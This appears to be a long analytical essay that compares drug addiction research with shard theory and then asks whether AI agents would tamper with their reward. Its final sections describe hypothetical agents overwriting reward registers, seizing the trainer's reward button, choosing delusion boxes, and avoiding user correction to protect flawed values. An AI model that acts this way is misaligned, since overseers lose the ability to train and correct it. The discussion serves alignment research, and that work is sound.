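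The best-known experiment of this kind is Rat Park. In 1978, Bruce Alexander and colleagues compared rats caged alone with rats housed together in a large enclosure with room to play and mate. Both groups could drink sweetened morphine, and in one condition the caged males drank 19 times as much as the males in Rat Park. But the groups were small, and taste may explain part of the difference because morphine is bitter. When Bruce Petrie tried to repeat the experiment in 1996, housing made no clear difference, possibly because the strain of rats had changed. The later choice experiments are better evidence that alternatives affect drug use.

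These results weaken the claim that drugs overwhelm everything else an animal cares about. They are less useful against the claim that animals seek reward, because sweetness and company are rewarding too. *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse* found that rats will work to activate the neurons that respond to meeting young companions. A rat that leaves cocaine for company could therefore be choosing the larger reward. Nobody has tested this explanation by checking whether rats still choose a companion that no longer activates those neurons.

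### How many people become dependent, and how many stop

Two large American surveys covered people's lifetime drug use. *Epidemiologic Analysis of Alcohol and Tobacco Use* reports that in the first, from the early 1990s, about 15% of people who had drunk alcohol and 32% of those who had used tobacco had become dependent at some point. Anthony, Warner and Kessler (1994) published the figures for illegal drugs from the same survey. Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) used the second survey, from the 2000s, to estimate how many users become dependent and how many later recover.

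| Drug | Users who became dependent, 1990s survey | Users who become dependent, 2000s survey | Dependent people who eventually recover | Years until half have recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 32% | 68% | 84% | 26 |
| Alcohol | 15% | 23% | 91% | 14 |
| Cocaine | 17% | 21% | 99% | 5 |
| Cannabis | 9% | 9% | 97% | 6 |
| Heroin | 23% | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |

The percentages depend on who counts as a user, which is probably one reason the two tobacco figures are so far apart. Estimates for cannabis also vary. *Challenging the "Inoffensiveness" of Regular Cannabis Use* cites a figure of one user in six or seven for Australia, New Zealand and the United States.

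The recovery rates are lifetime projections and are probably too high. Household surveys miss people who are in prison, homeless or dead. "Recovery" here means no longer meeting the criteria for dependence, so it includes people who still use the drug and some who will relapse. Even so, dependence on an illegal drug typically ends within years, and most people who recover do so without specialist treatment.

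The return of American soldiers from Vietnam was an unplanned test of how addiction responds to a change in circumstances. Heroin in Vietnam was cheap, and pure enough to smoke. Lee Robins and colleagues interviewed men who had come home in September 1971 and found that almost half had tried heroin or opium in Vietnam and about 20% had been addicted. Of the addicted men, only about 5% became addicted again in their first year back, and 12% within three years. Many more used heroin at least once after returning without becoming addicted again. Back home, the men were away from the places and people they associated with the drug, they had jobs and families, and heroin was harder to get. The study can't separate the effects of these changes.

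Trials that pay people to stay off drugs change only one incentive in their lives. Stephen Higgins and colleagues (1994) gave counselling to 40 people dependent on cocaine, and half of them also received vouchers for drug-free urine samples. In the voucher group, 75% completed the 24 weeks of treatment, compared with 40% of the others. Their longest unbroken period without cocaine averaged 11.7 weeks, compared with 6 weeks for the others. Vouchers could hardly have this effect if the drug had removed people's ability to respond to anything else. But many participants went back to cocaine, which is consistent with Redish's prediction that the more experience people have of a drug, the larger the reward they need to abstain.

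### A disorder of choice or a disease of the brain?

The psychologist Gene Heyman takes recovery rates and voucher trials as evidence that addiction is voluntary. In *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009), he argued that people quit for the same reasons that change other choices, such as money, family and the law. To explain why anyone would choose to go on harming themselves, he says that people usually compare today's options rather than whole ways of living.

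Suppose that for someone who rarely uses a drug, a day with it is worth 10 and a day without it is worth 7. Regular use builds tolerance and damages the rest of their life, until a day with the drug is worth 5 and a day without it is worth 3. Using the drug is the better choice each day, yet the person ends up with 5 a day when a life of mostly sober days would have averaged about 7. To quit, they must accept days worth 3 until the rest of their life improves.

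On Heyman's account, an addicted person is poor at maximizing reward over time. They can value each day correctly and still choose badly because they consider the days one at a time. Redish's agent also maximizes reward poorly, but because it overestimates the drug's value.

The philosopher Hanna Pickard also treats drug use as something people do for reasons, but doubts that one explanation fits everybody. The title of Pickard's 2026 book, *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?*, refers to the experiments in which rats had no alternative. For someone whose life offers little else, using a drug may make sense despite its harms. Others use drugs to relieve misery or to harm themselves, or because being an addict has become part of their identity. Pickard rejects the views that addiction is a moral failing and that it is always a brain disease, and argues that people can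 be responsible for what they do without deserving blame.

In 1997, Alan Leshner, then director of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, gave the best-known statement of the view that addiction is a disease. Volkow, Koob and McLellan (2016) support this view with a biological account in which repeated drug use dulls the brain's response to ordinary rewards, strengthens its response to drug cues and stress, and weakens the prefrontal circuits that restrain impulses.

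In *Addiction as a brain disease revised*, Markus Heilig and colleagues (2021) defended the disease view against the argument from recovery. They pointed out that people recover from many diseases, and that surveys include many mild cases that never reach a clinic. They also denied that a brain disease must eliminate choice. This is a fair answer to the claim that recovery alone disproves the disease view. It also narrows the disagreement, since Heyman accepts that drugs change the brain and that those changes influence choice.

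The results from Pascoli's mice don't fully support either side. The mice's persistence depended on a physical change in the brain, as the disease view predicts. But in *The transition to compulsion in addiction*, Lüscher contrasts this model, in which decision-making areas drive the compulsion more strongly, with human and animal evidence for habit and weakened prefrontal control.

### What the rates count against

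Most people who try cocaine do not organize their lives around it, and most rats do not prefer it to saccharin, so reinforcement does not always produce reward-seekers. But all of these figures are consistent with the weaker claim that it sometimes does. This possibility alarmed Gray in the exchange about heroin, and learning that only a fifth of users become dependent would not address that concern.

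A diagnosis of dependence is based on signs such as withdrawal and failed attempts to cut down. Many dependent smokers hold jobs and raise children, so the percentages probably overestimate how often a drug takes over behaviour. They also don't measure how often people come to want reward, because none of the surveys tested whether people would choose the drug or its effect on the brain if they could have only one.

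Exposure matters even more. In the 1990s survey, 0.4% of people had been dependent on heroin, but the rate was 23% among the roughly 1.5% who had ever used it. Most of the people who never became dependent provide no evidence about what heroin's reinforcement does, because they never received it. Some had declined it because they foresaw what it would do, as Turner describes, but others had never come across it.

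The rate of addiction among a drug's users also depends on which people seek it out and on their circumstances. In Vietnam, where heroin was easy to get and there was little else to do, more than two fifths of the soldiers who tried heroin or opium became addicted. The highest rate comes from direct brain stimulation at the most effective site, the medial forebrain bundle. All seven of Rossi and Stutz's rats with an electrode there gave up both food and water for the stimulation.

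## How do shard theorists explain addiction?

Shard theorists have written about addiction mostly in posts and comments about other things, and most of the remarks are Turner's. Together they explain how a drug could take over someone's life without that person ever wanting reward, and why most people don't let that happen.

### The cocaine shard

Turner treats addiction as an example of *value drift*, in which reinforcement greatly changes the balance among a person's shards. Cocaine produces a huge reward, so credit assignment strengthens the decision to take it far more than it would strengthen a decision to lick a lollipop. According to Turner, who calls this a simplification, the result is an unusually strong cocaine shard that is active in an unusually wide range of situations.

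The cleaning robot from the REINFORCE example shows how much the size of a reward can matter. A reward of 1 raised its chance of picking up trash from 20% to about 27%. With a reward of 10, the rule would have added 4 to the robot's parameter instead of 0.4, and the chance would have risen to 93% after one piece of trash. Nothing in the robot represents reward, so even the larger update would only make it more likely to pick up trash.

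This agrees with the blocking experiments, in which cocaine behaved like a large ordinary reward. But if one huge reward could build a dominant shard, most people who tried cocaine would become dependent on it, and only about a fifth do. Turner would have to add either that the reward is much smaller for some people, or that people's existing shards can usually withstand it.

It is also unclear why a larger reward should make a shard active in more situations. One possible reason is that credit assignment is crude. If it slightly strengthens the link between taking cocaine and incidental details such as the music or the time of night, a big enough reward would make even those weak links strong enough to affect behavior. Some evidence against this is that few of the soldiers who became addicted to heroin in Vietnam became addicted again at home, where little reminded them of the drug. But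 heroin was also harder to get at home.

The balance could also shift because the other shards weaken. According to Stanford Medicine (2025), the brain responds to repeated surges of dopamine by reducing the number and sensitivity of its dopamine receptors, which makes both the drug and everyday life less enjoyable. Friends and work might then provide less reinforcement to sustain the shards built around them. This would support Turner's account of addiction to stimulants, but perhaps not to other drugs. *Pavlov's dogs, dopamine and drug use* (2015) reports that low receptor availability does not consistently accompany addiction to opiates, cannabis or nicotine.

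### What the brain was thinking when the reward came

The size of a reward affects how strongly it reinforces the brain's thoughts, but not which thoughts it reinforces. Turner illustrates this with a kidnapper who ties someone to a chair and stimulates their reward circuitry, hoping to turn them into an addict. In principle, Turner argues, the victim could keep their values intact by pretending hard enough to be saving a puppy's life. Because the brain can't observe what really caused the reward, credit assignment can work only on the brain's own thoughts. If the pretence were good enough, the stimulation would therefore make the victim more altruistic.

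In another version, the captors blindfold someone, fake the feel and smell of a lollipop, and stimulate the taste buds directly. Turner thinks this person could not go home valuing electrical stimulation of the tongue. Turner came to the idea by doubting Pope's claim that wireheading always makes someone more of a wireheader, and concluded that it usually does but doesn't have to.

Turner accepts that people probably can't fool their own credit assignment this thoroughly. One commenter added that the trick requires losing touch with reality whenever the reward arrives, so it could only help against rewards that are rare and predictable. But the principle has some support from real cases. Some Parkinson's patients whose medicine stimulates their dopamine receptors come to crave gambling, and rats that received amygdala stimulation near a shock rod were attracted to the rod. In both cases,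 the stimulation seems to have made something else attractive, but it may have done so by increasing wanting in the moment, without any credit assignment.

The principle helps Turner less with ordinary drug use. Someone injecting heroin usually knows that a rush is coming and may be thinking about little else. Credit assignment should then strengthen thoughts about the rush as well as the needle. In Turner's pizza example, a diner who keeps thinking about how rewarding the pizza will be can become a reward optimizer this way. A rush is a feeling and not the learning signal itself, but years of looking forward to the next one would tend to train someone to care about their own internal states.

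### Refusing the first dose

If a drug changes people's values, anyone who sees the change coming has a reason to refuse it. Foreseeing the change doesn't require neuroscience. In the comments on *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner points out that people noticed long ago that giving in to a vice makes them more likely to give in again. A person also decides whether to take the first dose using values the drug has not yet altered. Byrnes made a similar argument about exploration. A learner that tried everything many times would certainly become addicted to cocaine, but it would also drop an anvil on its own head. Foresight can keep a learner from trying cocaine just as it can keep it from dropping the anvil.

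In a 2023 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI alignment, Pope used the example of cocaine to criticize a prediction about AI systems. Some researchers expect that an agent with its own goal would collect as much reward as it could during training, to keep training from changing that goal. Pope applied the same strategy to a person who wants to increase the number of geese. That person would have to seek out the most rewarding experiences available, including cocaine, which would be a strange way to preserve their goal.

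Refusing a drug is only weak evidence for shards, though, because someone who cared only about reward might refuse it too. People lose money, health and company through addiction, so it could easily reduce their total reward over a lifetime. In a later forum discussion, a commenter who had researched dopamine argued that people do optimize for reward but do it badly. On this view, someone turns down a lifetime of perfect simulated experiences because the thought of abandoning their family is vivid enough to outweigh all the pleasure they can imagine.

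An electrode would be a better test, because it could remove most of the drawbacks. A commenter called GeneSmith observed that many people could afford carers to keep them alive and stimulated for decades, but knew of nobody who had chosen this for pleasure. In the AXRP interview, Pope explains that the brain's internal evaluations guide behaviour without being its goal, so people don't want surgery that would merely convince them that everything was going well. Fear of brain surgery may also explain some of the reluctance. But people's reluctance beforehand is weak evidence of what they would do afterwards, as the case of the woman who spent whole days operating her thalamic electrode shows.

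Foresight evidently doesn't protect everyone, since many people who know what addiction is still become addicted. A story about religion in Turner's discussion of value drift may help explain why. Alice, an atheist, is dating Rick, who is religious. Her shards for pleasing Rick favour converting, but her other shards would oppose an explicit plan to convert. They accept a plan to go to church out of respect for Rick. Going to church brings reward, and over time Alice develops a religion shard and converts. In the same way, someone who would reject a plan to become addicted might accept a plan to spend the evening with friends who use a drug.

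One commenter objected that if all of Alice's shards share one model of the world, the prediction that she will convert should be available to her atheist shard too. Turner replied, as a best guess, that some planning may be unconscious, so that not every prediction is available to every shard.

### Ketamine before maths

Peli Grietzer, another contributor to these discussions, suggested that people can sometimes avoid addiction without foresight if they learn fast enough. Suppose a man who cares a lot about maths, and knows little about drugs, takes ketamine before an evening's study. He enjoys himself, so credit assignment makes him more likely to take it again. But the studying goes terribly, so he also learns that ketamine interferes with it. The next evening, his maths shard uses this knowledge to steer him away from the ketamine, and the shard formed by a single dose is too weak to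 outweigh it.

Grietzer proposed an experiment in which trainers first reward a game-playing agent for jumping high, then add green potions that lower its jumps but multiply its reward by enough to make drinking them worthwhile. He tentatively predicted that the agent would try the potions and then avoid them, because it would already have a shard opposed to anything that lowered its jumps. If it kept drinking them, it would look more like a reward optimizer.

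The ketamine example depends on a modest reward, whereas Turner's cocaine account depends on a huge one. If a dose of cocaine had the same effect on the man as a reward of 10 had on the robot, his new shard might well lead him to take the drug again the next evening. He also discovered the harm within hours, whereas smoking may not damage anything a smoker cares about for decades, and reinforcement could by then have strengthened the habit thousands of times. The ketamine example also requires the man's maths shard to be active when someone offers him the drug, which is more likely at his desk than at a party.

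### Who becomes addicted?

Gray objected to Turner that people do become addicted to heroin. Gray added that people often avoid heroin because they have heard how it turned out for others, and that this strategy would not scale to a superintelligence. Turner was less sure that it would fail to scale, because a warning about how an action would change one's values is useful to an agent with almost any values.

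Turner mainly answered that a designer who understood why people differ in their susceptibility to heroin could make that susceptibility negligible with "relatively few bits of optimization". Each bit halves the options, so picking the least susceptible person out of a thousand takes about ten bits.

However, this works only if the differences come from something a designer can choose. Some of the variation among soldiers probably came from their circumstances, and even genetically identical mice differed in how they responded to shocks. There may also be much less variation when the reward is strong enough. All seven rats with electrodes in the medial forebrain bundle gave up food and water, which suggests that some of the differences between people arise because heroin isn't a strong enough reward, and not because of how strong their other values are.

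GeneSmith had credited shard theory with explaining how people avoid wireheading. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied with the more basic objection that people don't avoid it. Billions of people spend hours a day on social media, television and video games, which Miller counts as ways of hacking the reward system. He thinks a theory of human values should explain both why people are drawn to such things and why they resist them, including why some people become addicted to fentanyl and others don't. GeneSmith conceded that shard theory was incomplete without a description of how genes vary the learning process.

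Pope's AXRP interview offers a partial explanation of why some people become addicted and others don't. Pope assumes that genes and environment matter about equally for any behavioural trait, and that genes work largely by shaping the reward circuitry. Someone whose circuitry responds strongly to sugar is more likely to grow up liking sweets. Similarly, someone whose circuitry responds strongly to opioids might build a stronger fentanyl shard from the same dose. This explanation would be circular if addiction were the only evidence of a strong response, so to test it, researchers would need to measure the response first and then predict who becomes addicted.

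### The direct-hijack reply

A simpler defense of Turner is that drugs act on the brain's learning signal itself, so addiction isn't evidence about ordinary reinforcement. No shard theorist seems to have stated this *direct-hijack reply* in full, and Pope doesn't make it in the AXRP interview, so any full version has to be reconstructed.

The strongest version of the shard theorists' explanation starts from how rewards normally reach the brain. The senses must first detect food or a friend's smile, and innate circuits then assess it before any learning signal strengthens what came before. Those circuits limit how large the signal can be. The signal also shrinks as the reward becomes predictable, and food becomes less attractive as a person fills up. A drug bypasses all of this by setting the signal from outside, making it stronger and longer-lasting than any meal could. On this account, Turner's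 claim is about what reinforcement builds when this machinery is working, so the behavior of addicted people is not a fair test of it.

The reply fits stimulants best because they raise dopamine directly, although the blocking experiments suggest that even cocaine's signal shrinks as the drug becomes predictable. It fits heroin less well. *Pavlov’s dogs, dopamine and drug use* cites a review by Nutt and colleagues, who concluded that dopamine is central to stimulant addiction but plays a smaller part, "if any", in addiction to other drugs, particularly opiates and cannabis. A defender could answer that opioids act on another part of the reward system. That may be true, but the defender would then need evidence that this part also carries a learning signal.

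Behaviour can also become compulsive without any drug. Stanford Medicine says that addictive behaviours, like addictive substances, cause exaggerated dopamine surges. A slot machine affects the brain only through the eyes and ears, so a gambler who loses a house to one has received only ordinary reinforcement, even if the machine's designers made it unusually effective.

Food raises the same difficulty. A commenter on Turner's essay thought it was a better example of wireheading than drugs because it is legal, socially acceptable and everywhere. Turner agreed that this was evidence for reward-seeking, but only weak evidence, since many people don't care much about delicious food and few organize their lives around it. The commenter answered that fullness limits how much people can eat, but admitted that not many people purge just to eat more. Another commenter described obesity as a weak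 form of wireheading and thought Turner was too optimistic.

This doesn't establish that overeaters want reward. Someone who can't stop eating cake may have a strong cake shard, just as the baby had a juice shard. But overeating does show that ordinary reinforcement can build desires that people regret and can't easily control, so the direct-hijack reply can't explain all such desires as outside interference.

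Even where the reply works, it supports less of Turner's claim than it seems to. It shows that a brain need not seek reward if nothing has interfered with its learning signal. Wireheading is by definition interference with that signal, so the reply doesn't cover a brain that has already started wireheading.

### Is reward only a secondary value?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner expects reward to be only a secondary value, partly because of when thoughts about reward develop. On a model that Turner holds only weakly, a learner develops them after thoughts about other things, such as trash or juice. To the suggestion that thoughts about reward might come first, Turner replies that a robot that puts trash away in a blue room could just as well learn to do so in order to see a blue wall, which nobody expects.

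The comparison isn't quite fair, because reward will still be there whenever reinforcement happens, while the wall in the next room won't be blue. Turner concedes something similar about machines trained on many tasks. All the tasks could strengthen thoughts about reward, but each strengthens thoughts about its own subject only in a narrow range of situations. People's lives are similarly varied. Pizza, music and cocaine have little in common except that they feel good, so someone who enjoys many pleasures might gradually learn to look for the feeling.

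Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, questioned whether primary and secondary values can be clearly separated. A learner might value reward instrumentally, as a means to something else, or terminally, for its own sake. Ngo argued that this difference is fuzzy in people. If reward is likely to become a strong instrumental value, that is some reason to think it could plausibly become a terminal one too, unless very different processes produce the two kinds of value.

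Pope's description of learning suggests that the processes are not very different. Pope told AXRP that if a dog always hears a certain sound before it gets a treat, the sound eventually becomes rewarding in itself. Similarly, a person who takes opioids only to relieve pain could come to want them even after the pain has gone. The drug would then have changed from a means into an end, and a good feeling could change in the same way if someone regularly used it as a guide to what was worth doing.

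Turner comes close to conceding this at the end of the discussion of value drift, writing that trying cocaine strongly strengthens decision-making that uses cocaine and that "pursues rewarding activities". The quoted phrase could mean only that the person will go to more parties, take other drugs and gamble more, in which case cocaine has strengthened several shards, each with its own object. But it could also mean that the person gets better at working out what would be most rewarding and doing it. That is a general disposition to choose by expected reward, which is what reinforcement produces according to the objection from addiction.

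If the second reading is right, Turner's replies don't fit together well. A secondary value stays secondary only while other values are stronger, and on Turner's account cocaine can make a new shard stronger than almost anything else. If cocaine also strengthens the pursuit of reward in general, heavy use could make that pursuit a person's main motive. Turner could still say that this is rare and that most people never let it start. The habits of addicted people also give the second reading only limited support. Many care about a particular drug and search for pebbles that look like it, whereas someone choosing purely by expected reward would be more flexible.

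### Does the account predict anything new?

Pope admits in the AXRP interview that most of shard theory's successes have been in explaining things people already knew. For example, the theory explains that people don't feel especially anxious around tall sunflowers because no innate reward circuitry responds to them. Its account of addiction mostly has the same limitation, because incentive sensitization had already explained why cues trigger craving, why the craving is for a drug and its equipment, and why craving can override a sincere decision to stop.

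Pope's best example of a conflict between shards is someone who hides the Oreos. If people gave fixed weights to biscuits and fitness, they would have no reason to hide the biscuits. But if seeing an Oreo activates an Oreo shard, they have a good reason to hide the Oreos while other shards are active. Similarly, the woman with the thalamic electrode begged for someone to limit her access to it, and then demanded it back. But this doesn't favour shard theory over its rival. Holton and Berridge (2014), who take a middle path between compulsion and choice, argue that people can't do much about their dopamine system but may still be able to control how it affects their actions.

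Shard theory and incentive sensitization do differ over how craving grows. In shard theory, reinforcement has to build it, while a sensitized brain can suddenly want a drug more without any new learning. Scientific American's *Dopamine* describes a related dispute over whether dopamine signals desire or helps the brain predict rewards. The rats that ran to the salt lever as soon as they were short of salt are a problem for any theory that explains wanting by reinforcement alone. Pope accepts Byrnes's explanation, in which innate circuits make the predicted salt attractive when the body needs it. With that addition, shard theory can allow for sudden changes in wanting, but it becomes harder to distinguish from incentive sensitization.

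The kidnapper story suggests a more distinctive prediction. If credit assignment depends on what the brain was thinking, two people who get the same dose of the same drug could end up wanting different things. Suppose some hospital patients press a button for their morphine, knowing what it is, while others unknowingly receive identical doses through a drip. Turner's account predicts more craving for morphine in the first group, even if the drug has sensitized both groups equally. People who receive opioids for pain develop drug problems much less often than people who try heroin become addicted, which is consistent with this prediction. But those groups also differ in their doses, their circumstances and their reasons for taking the drug, so the comparison can't settle the question.

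Grietzer's example suggests another prediction, that a drug should be less addictive if it quickly and obviously damages something the user already cares about. Incentive sensitization gives no particular reason to expect this. Tobacco fits the prediction, since it does its worst damage decades later and had the highest rate of dependence in both American surveys. But tobacco is also legal, cheap and easy to use all day, which could also explain the high rate. Heyman's theory, in which people compare only today's options, would make the same prediction.

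## Would an AI agent that understands its reward choose to tamper with it for the first time?

In *reward tampering*, an artificial agent interferes with the process that computes or records its reward, for example by overwriting the number in memory. Successful tampering can bring more reward than any way of doing the intended task, so reinforcement would then favour doing it again. An agent that has never tampered is like a person who has never taken a drug. It may know that tampering would bring a large reward, but nothing has yet strengthened its tendency to tamper.

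### The reward button

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner expects the trash robot not to press its trainer's button, because doing so would make it stop caring about trash. Turner thinks the same applies to most goals, since an agent that stops caring about a goal is less likely to achieve it. Before an agent could become a reward optimizer, it would come to pursue something that had regularly accompanied reward, and it would then have a reason to protect that goal.

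Pope adds in a footnote that the robot would probably want control of the button anyway, to prevent anyone from using it to change the robot's values. Pope classes this as seeking power, not reward. The distinction matters for Turner's thesis, but the trainer would lose control of the button in either case.

In the comments, Turner gives the example of an agent that has always received a reward of 1 for finding raspberries and now faces a maze that leads to a blueberry worth 100. If the agent understands its own training, it can foresee that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries and find fewer raspberries. It therefore never enters the maze and is never rewarded for doing so. Turner gives the same answer to the convergence theorem, which implies that a learner would end up crossing the world for cocaine. The theorem requires the learner to keep trying everything, but an agent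 that chooses its own experiences can decline to do that.

Turner makes an exception for AIXI, a theoretical agent that does whatever it predicts will bring the most reward. Turner accepts that AIXI would kill its operators and wirehead forever, but doubts that real training produces anything like it.

### Byrnes's weak and strong drives

Steven Byrnes mostly agrees with Turner, but focuses on agents that plan and never stop learning, as Byrnes thinks human brains do. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes compares such an agent to a planner with "a little demon" that keeps editing its desires. When the planner gets more reward than its desires implied, the demon makes whatever the planner was just thinking about more desirable. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it can't act on a reward that hasn't arrived.

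Byrnes gives cocaine as an example. Byrnes has never taken it and knows from neuroscience papers that it would produce intense feelings, but feels almost nothing when imagining it. People get addicted by using cocaine, not by reading about it. Byrnes therefore sees wireheading as an attractor that agents get stuck in once they have tried it. Until then, an agent judges the plan by values that wireheading has not yet changed.

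Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, a desire for more reward if other things are equal, from a strong one, in which reward is all the agent cares about. Byrnes expects planning agents to have the weak drive by default, because they will sometimes be thinking about reward when it arrives. But the idea of reward should get only modest credit, because credit tends to go to whatever comes slightly before the reward. Also, once "eating candy" predicts a reward, there is no prediction error left to make a later idea, such as "certain signals in my brain", attractive too, as in blocking. Finally, learning may favour simple sensory patterns over abstract ideas.

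The strong drive is easy to avoid partly because of how Byrnes defines it. An agent that cared 99 times as much about reward as about everything else combined would have only a weak drive. Many addicted people still love their children, so they would count as weak wireheaders too. Even a drive that is weak in the ordinary sense would make an agent tamper with its reward if doing so didn't set back its other goals.

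Byrnes is less optimistic than Turner about a button the agent can see. *Reward button alignment* compares such a button to an addictive drug, which a person or animal will want again after a few hits. If a trainer presses a button after each piece of trash, the press comes closer to the reward than the trash does, so credit assignment may well favour the press. Byrnes thinks an agent trained this way would probably want the button pressed, and would take control of it if it could. In the earlier post, Byrnes said only that a robot "might or might not" want to grab its trainer's remote control.

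Byrnes argues that even this agent need not want to open the wall and short the wire behind the button, because doing so would destroy the thing it cares about and make it stop caring. A critic objected that this depends too finely on how intelligent the agent is. A slightly less intelligent agent might settle for a video of the button being pressed, and a slightly more intelligent one might go for the wire instead of the button. Byrnes replied that the agent would soon lose interest in the video because it brought no reward, and that knowing about the wire doesn't make an agent want to use it.

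The critic also took people's reluctance to try cocaine as a sign that evolution, not learning within a lifetime, makes us care about the real world. If so, an agent trained only by reinforcement would lack this protection. Byrnes draws the opposite conclusion, that reinforcement learners need not want cocaine, because people are reinforcement learners and many don't want it. Both views explain why people refuse drugs, so we can't use that refusal to choose between them.

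### Three ways to score a plan

Suppose an agent has ten turns, and on each it can either do its task or press a button it has never tried. The task has a learned value of 1 and brings a reward of 1. The button has a learned value of 0, but the agent correctly predicts that each press would bring a reward of 10. A single press would change the agent's values enough that it would press it on every later turn.

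The table compares doing the task on all ten turns with pressing the button on the first turn. In the last column, curiosity raises the learned value of the first press from 0 to 2.

| How the agent scores plans | Task every turn | Button first | Button first, with curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| By learned value, expecting no change in itself | 10 | 0 + 9 = 9 | 2 + 9 = 11 |
| By predicted reward | 10 | 10 × 10 = 100 | 100 |
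| By learned value, foreseeing value drift | 10 | 0 | 2 |

An agent that scores plans by predicted reward presses the button whether or not it is curious. An agent that scores them by learned value, but doesn't foresee any change in itself, refuses without curiosity. A little curiosity is enough to make it press, because it wrongly expects to return to its task afterwards. Turner's raspberry-seeker, in the bottom row, foresees nine turns of pressing that are worthless by its present values, so it refuses even when it is curious.

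A commenter, jacob_cannell, called the raspberry-seeker a "bizarre combination". To predict that the blueberry would retrain it, the agent must already predict a large reward, and cannell argued that any sensible planner would then pursue that reward. Cannell also argued that an agent that avoided every change to its values would have trouble learning, since each discovery of a better plan is such a change. Turner answered that people can foresee the pull of a vice, but wasn't sure when such foresight would be strong enough to change an agent's behavior.

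Another reader defended Turner by pointing out that planners commonly judge imagined futures by learned value. cannell thought this made little difference, because EfficientZero, a game-playing system that plans with a learned model, also uses imagined futures to train its learned values. If it predicted a reward of 10 for the button, the button's learned value would soon rise from 0 towards 10, even if the agent had never pressed it. The agent in the top row would become much like the one in the middle row. cannell bet that EfficientZero would take the blueberry.

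The agent's choice therefore depends largely on where the prediction of 10 comes from. The planners Byrnes describes can't use the true reward function to evaluate an imagined future, so they learn a model of reward from experience. That model may give the untried button a low score even if the agent knows that the button sends a reward. In that case the learned value stays near 0. A planner that can use everything it knows to predict its reward would behave as cannell expects.

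Seth Herd, the former dopamine researcher who thinks people pursue reward badly, expects more capable agents to do it well. Herd means agents that can accurately estimate their total future reward and base their choices on it. Another commenter objected that plenty of very rational people give up pleasure for what they value most, so any link between capability and reward-seeking in humans must be weak. Herd also thinks an agent would have to plan carefully to keep receiving reward, and that its other motives would influence that planning.

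### What formal models add

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves results about idealized agents much like those in the table. (Tom Everitt, an AI safety researcher, is not the Barry Everitt who studies drug habits.) In the paper's example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function, the rule it uses to score outcomes, with one that always returns the maximum score of 1. A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then, so it makes the replacement. An "ignorant" agent uses its current function but doesn't see that the replacement would change its behaviour. The model attaches no penalty to the replacement, so this agent is indifferent and may make it by accident. A "realistic" agent uses its current function and foresees that its future self would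 play bad chess, so it refuses.

The last result supports Turner, but a footnote limits it to changes in the utility function, so it doesn't cover an agent that instead alters the chess program to report wins. If the agent's present utility function is the reward it receives, it has every reason to do this. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, describes a related result by Ring and Orseau, who showed that reward-maximizing agents will choose a "delusion box" that raises the reward they observe. Hibbard calls this a precise analogy to Olds and Milner's rat. The analogy doesn't hold for a first choice, because the rat had received stimulation before it worked for more, whereas an agent that maximizes predicted reward needs no such experience to choose the box.

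The foresight that keeps an agent from tampering with its reward can also make it resist correction. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple grid world in which an agent should collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. If the agent visits its user, the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on tiles that change which objects are rewarded. A reward maximizer makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding and collects them all. An agent that judges plans by its current reward function, and foresees how a new one would change its behaviour, avoids both the user and the tiles and keeps collecting rocks.

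The best result comes from an agent that uses its present reward function and ignores how future changes to that function would affect its behaviour. It has no reason to avoid the user or to touch the tiles, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds. But the agent that found its way to the button through a little curiosity, in the example above, was of the same kind. Designers may have to choose between an agent that protects its values, including bad ones, and an agent that accepts correction but whose values can also change by accident.

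These proofs don't show which kind of agent training will produce. Everitt and colleagues define a reinforcement learning agent as one that optimizes its total reward, and Turner denies that reinforcement usually creates such agents.

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) built a learner that checks for value drift. When an experience brings a surprising reward, the learner simulates further training with and without that experience. It scores both results by its present learned values and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. They tested it on four grid worlds and three simulated robots, each with a flaw in the reward that ordinary learners exploited. The new learner performed about as well as one trained on the true objective.

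However, the learner needed initial data that contained no such exploits, so that it had sound values to judge by. In one grid world, stepping on a bucket made every tomato look watered, and the method worked only because the researchers supplied a model of the world that the bucket didn't affect. The learner also checks a surprising reward after receiving it, so the check doesn't prevent the first instance of tampering, though the learner can then refuse to learn from that reward.

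### Tampering without wanting reward

Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, agrees with Turner that reinforcement doesn't by default produce agents that want reward, but argues that the agents it produces may wirehead anyway. Gao points out that when an agent runs on a computer that is part of its own environment, "reward" isn't one clearly defined thing for it to want. It could want a particular memory register to hold a large number, or a transistor to misfire. These are states of the world that an agent could want, just as it could want trash to be in a can. Training selects policies for the reward they bring, and some of the policies that bring the most aim at registers, so a powerful enough training algorithm would tend to find them.

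Like Pope, a commenter argued that training can't strengthen tampering until it has occurred. Gao thought this assumed a weak algorithm, and that a stronger one could use its own model of the world to decide what the agent should try next. For instance, if a person's reward circuitry could plan a little, it might steer them towards a drug they hadn't yet recognized as addictive. But Gao thought human reward circuitry was too simple to take electrodes into account until someone had implanted one.

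REINFORCE has no such ability, so the commenter's reply is a good defence of Turner for the methods the essay covers. But the agent's safety then depends on a limitation of its training algorithm, and designers have reasons to remove that limitation.

### Pressing the button by accident

An agent that is still learning may press the button before it can foresee anything. If random exploration gives it a 0.1% chance of doing so in each episode of training, the chance of at least one press in 1,000 episodes is

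$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

or about 63%. After 5,000 episodes it is over 99%. To keep the risk over 1,000 episodes below 5%, the chance in each would have to be no more than about 1 in 20,000. A single press could matter a great deal, since under the cleaning robot's learning rule a reward of 10 would raise a 0.1% chance of pressing to about 13%.

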